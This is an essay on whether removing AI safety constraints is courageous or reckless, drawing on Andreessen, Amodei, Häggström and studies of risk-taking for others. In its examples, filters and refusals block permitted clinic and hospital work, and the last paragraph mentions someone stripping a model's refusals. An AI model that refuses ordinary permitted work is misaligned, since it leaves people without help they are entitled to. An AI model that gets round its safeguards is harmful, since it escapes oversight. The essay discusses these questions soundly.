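Too much caution can also be a vice. Suppose a filter stops a model from advising rural clinics. Removing it would save 1,000 patients a year but carry a 1% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, an expected loss of 100. A single accident could ruin an official who removes the filter, while one who keeps it will probably never be blamed, because no family will learn that the model would have saved their child. Keeping the filter just to avoid blame seems cowardly, since 900 more people would die on average.

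Fears about new technology have often been exaggerated. The harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not occur, and the first nuclear test in 1945 did not ignite the atmosphere. People working on these technologies had to continue while sensible critics told them to stop.

The best-known recent statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who says he believes in bravery and in "leaps into the unknown". He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is a form of murder. He calls the precautionary principle deeply immoral and blames it for keeping Western countries from building more nuclear power stations, which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in his lifetime. His firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc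 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation first broadcast in 2023.

Andreessen is right that delay has victims who are easy to overlook. But if failing to prevent a death is murder, then so is leaving out a safeguard that would have prevented one. His argument also works much better against stopping a technology than against making it safer, since a nuclear power station with a containment building still produces electricity. Yet he lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology, as if they were equivalent to a ban.

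The record of past pioneers is also of limited reassurance, because people remember the inventors whose critics were wrong. Many overconfident early aviators killed mainly themselves, so others could learn from their mistakes, which would be impossible if similar overconfidence killed everyone.

### Amodei's appeal to courage

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeals to courage for a different purpose. He describes AI as a test of humanity's character. He wants the people closest to the technology to first tell the truth about it, then persuade everyone else that it matters. He says "a time for courage" will follow, when enough people must stand on principle despite threats to their income and safety.

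This is much closer to Aristotle's view of courage than Andreessen's leaps are, because the brave people would be risking something of their own. Amodei is encouraged that some companies have said they will accept real commercial costs to keep their models from helping bioterrorists. But in the same essay he calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company held back, others would build the technology almost as fast, and that if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thinks democracies could still gain a few years for more careful work by denying those countries advanced chips. In the essay, he therefore calls for the courage to speak out and accept regulation, but not the courage to stop. Later in the year, however, he argued for slowing the most advanced models.

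Häggström commends Amodei for speaking openly about the danger but is appalled by the end of Amodei's essay, which says he has seen enough courage and nobility to believe that "we can win". Häggström thinks this shows that Amodei sees himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future and might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone's consent.

The personal part of this criticism goes too far, since Amodei is praising other people's courage at least as much as his own. The worry about consent is stronger, because someone who believes he has a heroic task in history may find it easy to treat other people's reluctance as one more obstacle. The passage Häggström quotes contains no safeguard against that.

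Amodei's essay also shows how hard it is to predict the consequences of acting courageously. He says many people warned him that criticising government policy would bring Anthropic unfavourable treatment, but that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the following year. A month after he published this, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on Claude, which showed that the warning had been reasonable.

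### Whether people are more careless with others

Häggström's driver would be less worrying if people were naturally more careful with other people's lives than with their own. Psychologists have tested this, mostly with small amounts of money.

In *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, Fede, Jefferson and Romines (2026) asked 38 adults in a brain scanner to choose repeatedly between a guaranteed 25 cents and a gamble. The gamble was equally likely to win or lose $1 or $5, so its average payoff was zero. Participants were more willing to gamble when someone else would bear any loss than when they would bear it themselves.

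In some rounds, the participant would keep any winnings while another person bore any loss, the arrangement most like a company releasing a risky product. Brain areas linked to thinking about other people responded to this difference in who could gain and who could lose. Fede and her colleagues suggest that future studies could test whether presenting choices in these terms reduces the risks people take with others. The study had only 38 participants, though, so its results may not hold up in a larger one.

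Earlier research also gives reason for doubt. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for others and for themselves. But people took less risk for others in medical decisions and more in decisions about personal relationships. With money, they took more risk for others when choosing between gains and less when choosing between losses.

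Temperament also affects how much risk people take for others. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (2017), cautious people took more risk for strangers than for themselves, while risk-takers took less. Both groups took about as much risk for friends as for themselves. If this applied to AI, a risk-taking founder might be somewhat more careful when the risk fell on the public than when it fell on his own savings.

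*Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026) reports two studies of people in the taxi driver's position, where the chooser and someone else share the outcome. In the first, people gambled less when a partner would be affected too, but in the second, the partner made no difference.

These experiments don't show that people are generally reckless with others, and choices about losing $5 are a poor guide to decisions about mass death. Accountability may make people more careful. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment in which people took more risk with other people's money, but stopped doing so when the experimenters held them accountable. They also cite evidence that doctors choose more cautiously for patients than for themselves because they fear being sued. But accountability could also produce the timid official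 who lets the clinics' patients die.

### When restraint is braver

Holding back takes courage when you have something to lose by it. An engineer who refuses to approve a launch may lose her job, and a company that withholds a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 took some of the same courage, because Anthropic carried on. In each case, the person or company gives something up to make strangers safer, whereas a developer that drops a safeguard to win customers puts strangers at risk for its own gain.

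Restraint can also be easy or self-serving. A company isn't being brave when it withholds a model because its lawyers are nervous or because it wants to protect the price of its existing products. Restraint can also be brave and still be a mistake, as it would be if the engineer had misread a test and kept a useful medical tool from thousands of people.

Removing a safeguard can take courage too. Suppose a security researcher finds that a filter is stopping hospitals from repairing their computers. She publicly tells her employer about the problem, proposes lifting the filter only for those hospitals, and puts her name to the decision. She risks her career while keeping the danger to everyone else small.

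### What to ask about the decider

Whether removing safety constraints is courageous or reckless depends partly on who bears the loss if the decision is wrong. A person who mainly risks her own money, job or life has a claim to courage that someone who risks a stranger's life doesn't. We have to consider the likely harms as well as the worst one, because a founder who would die in a global catastrophe may still be safe from the cyberattacks that his model makes easier.

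One way to tell courage from recklessness is to ask what the decision-maker checked beforehand and whether the results could have changed the decision. Aristotle describes brave people as quiet before they act, and a developer can use that time to run tests. A developer that fixes its launch date before the results arrive may be confident, but it hasn't found out whether its confidence is justified.

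Whether a risky decision is courageous or reckless depends partly on which safer option the decider refused, and why. A surgeon is justified in attempting a dangerous operation only if the patient has no safer chance. A developer that could have given the model to 50 hospitals but published it instead needs a reason that would satisfy someone who later suffered an attack, and being first to publish is not such a reason.

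Finally, it matters whether anyone can hold the decision-maker to account. Andreessen accuses experts of playing God with other people's lives while enjoying "total insulation from the consequences". It is a good complaint, and it applies equally to a company that no outsider can inspect or overrule. A surgeon may have to explain a death to the family and to a court, but someone who strips a model's refusals and uploads the result under a false name has made sure they will never have to explain what it does.
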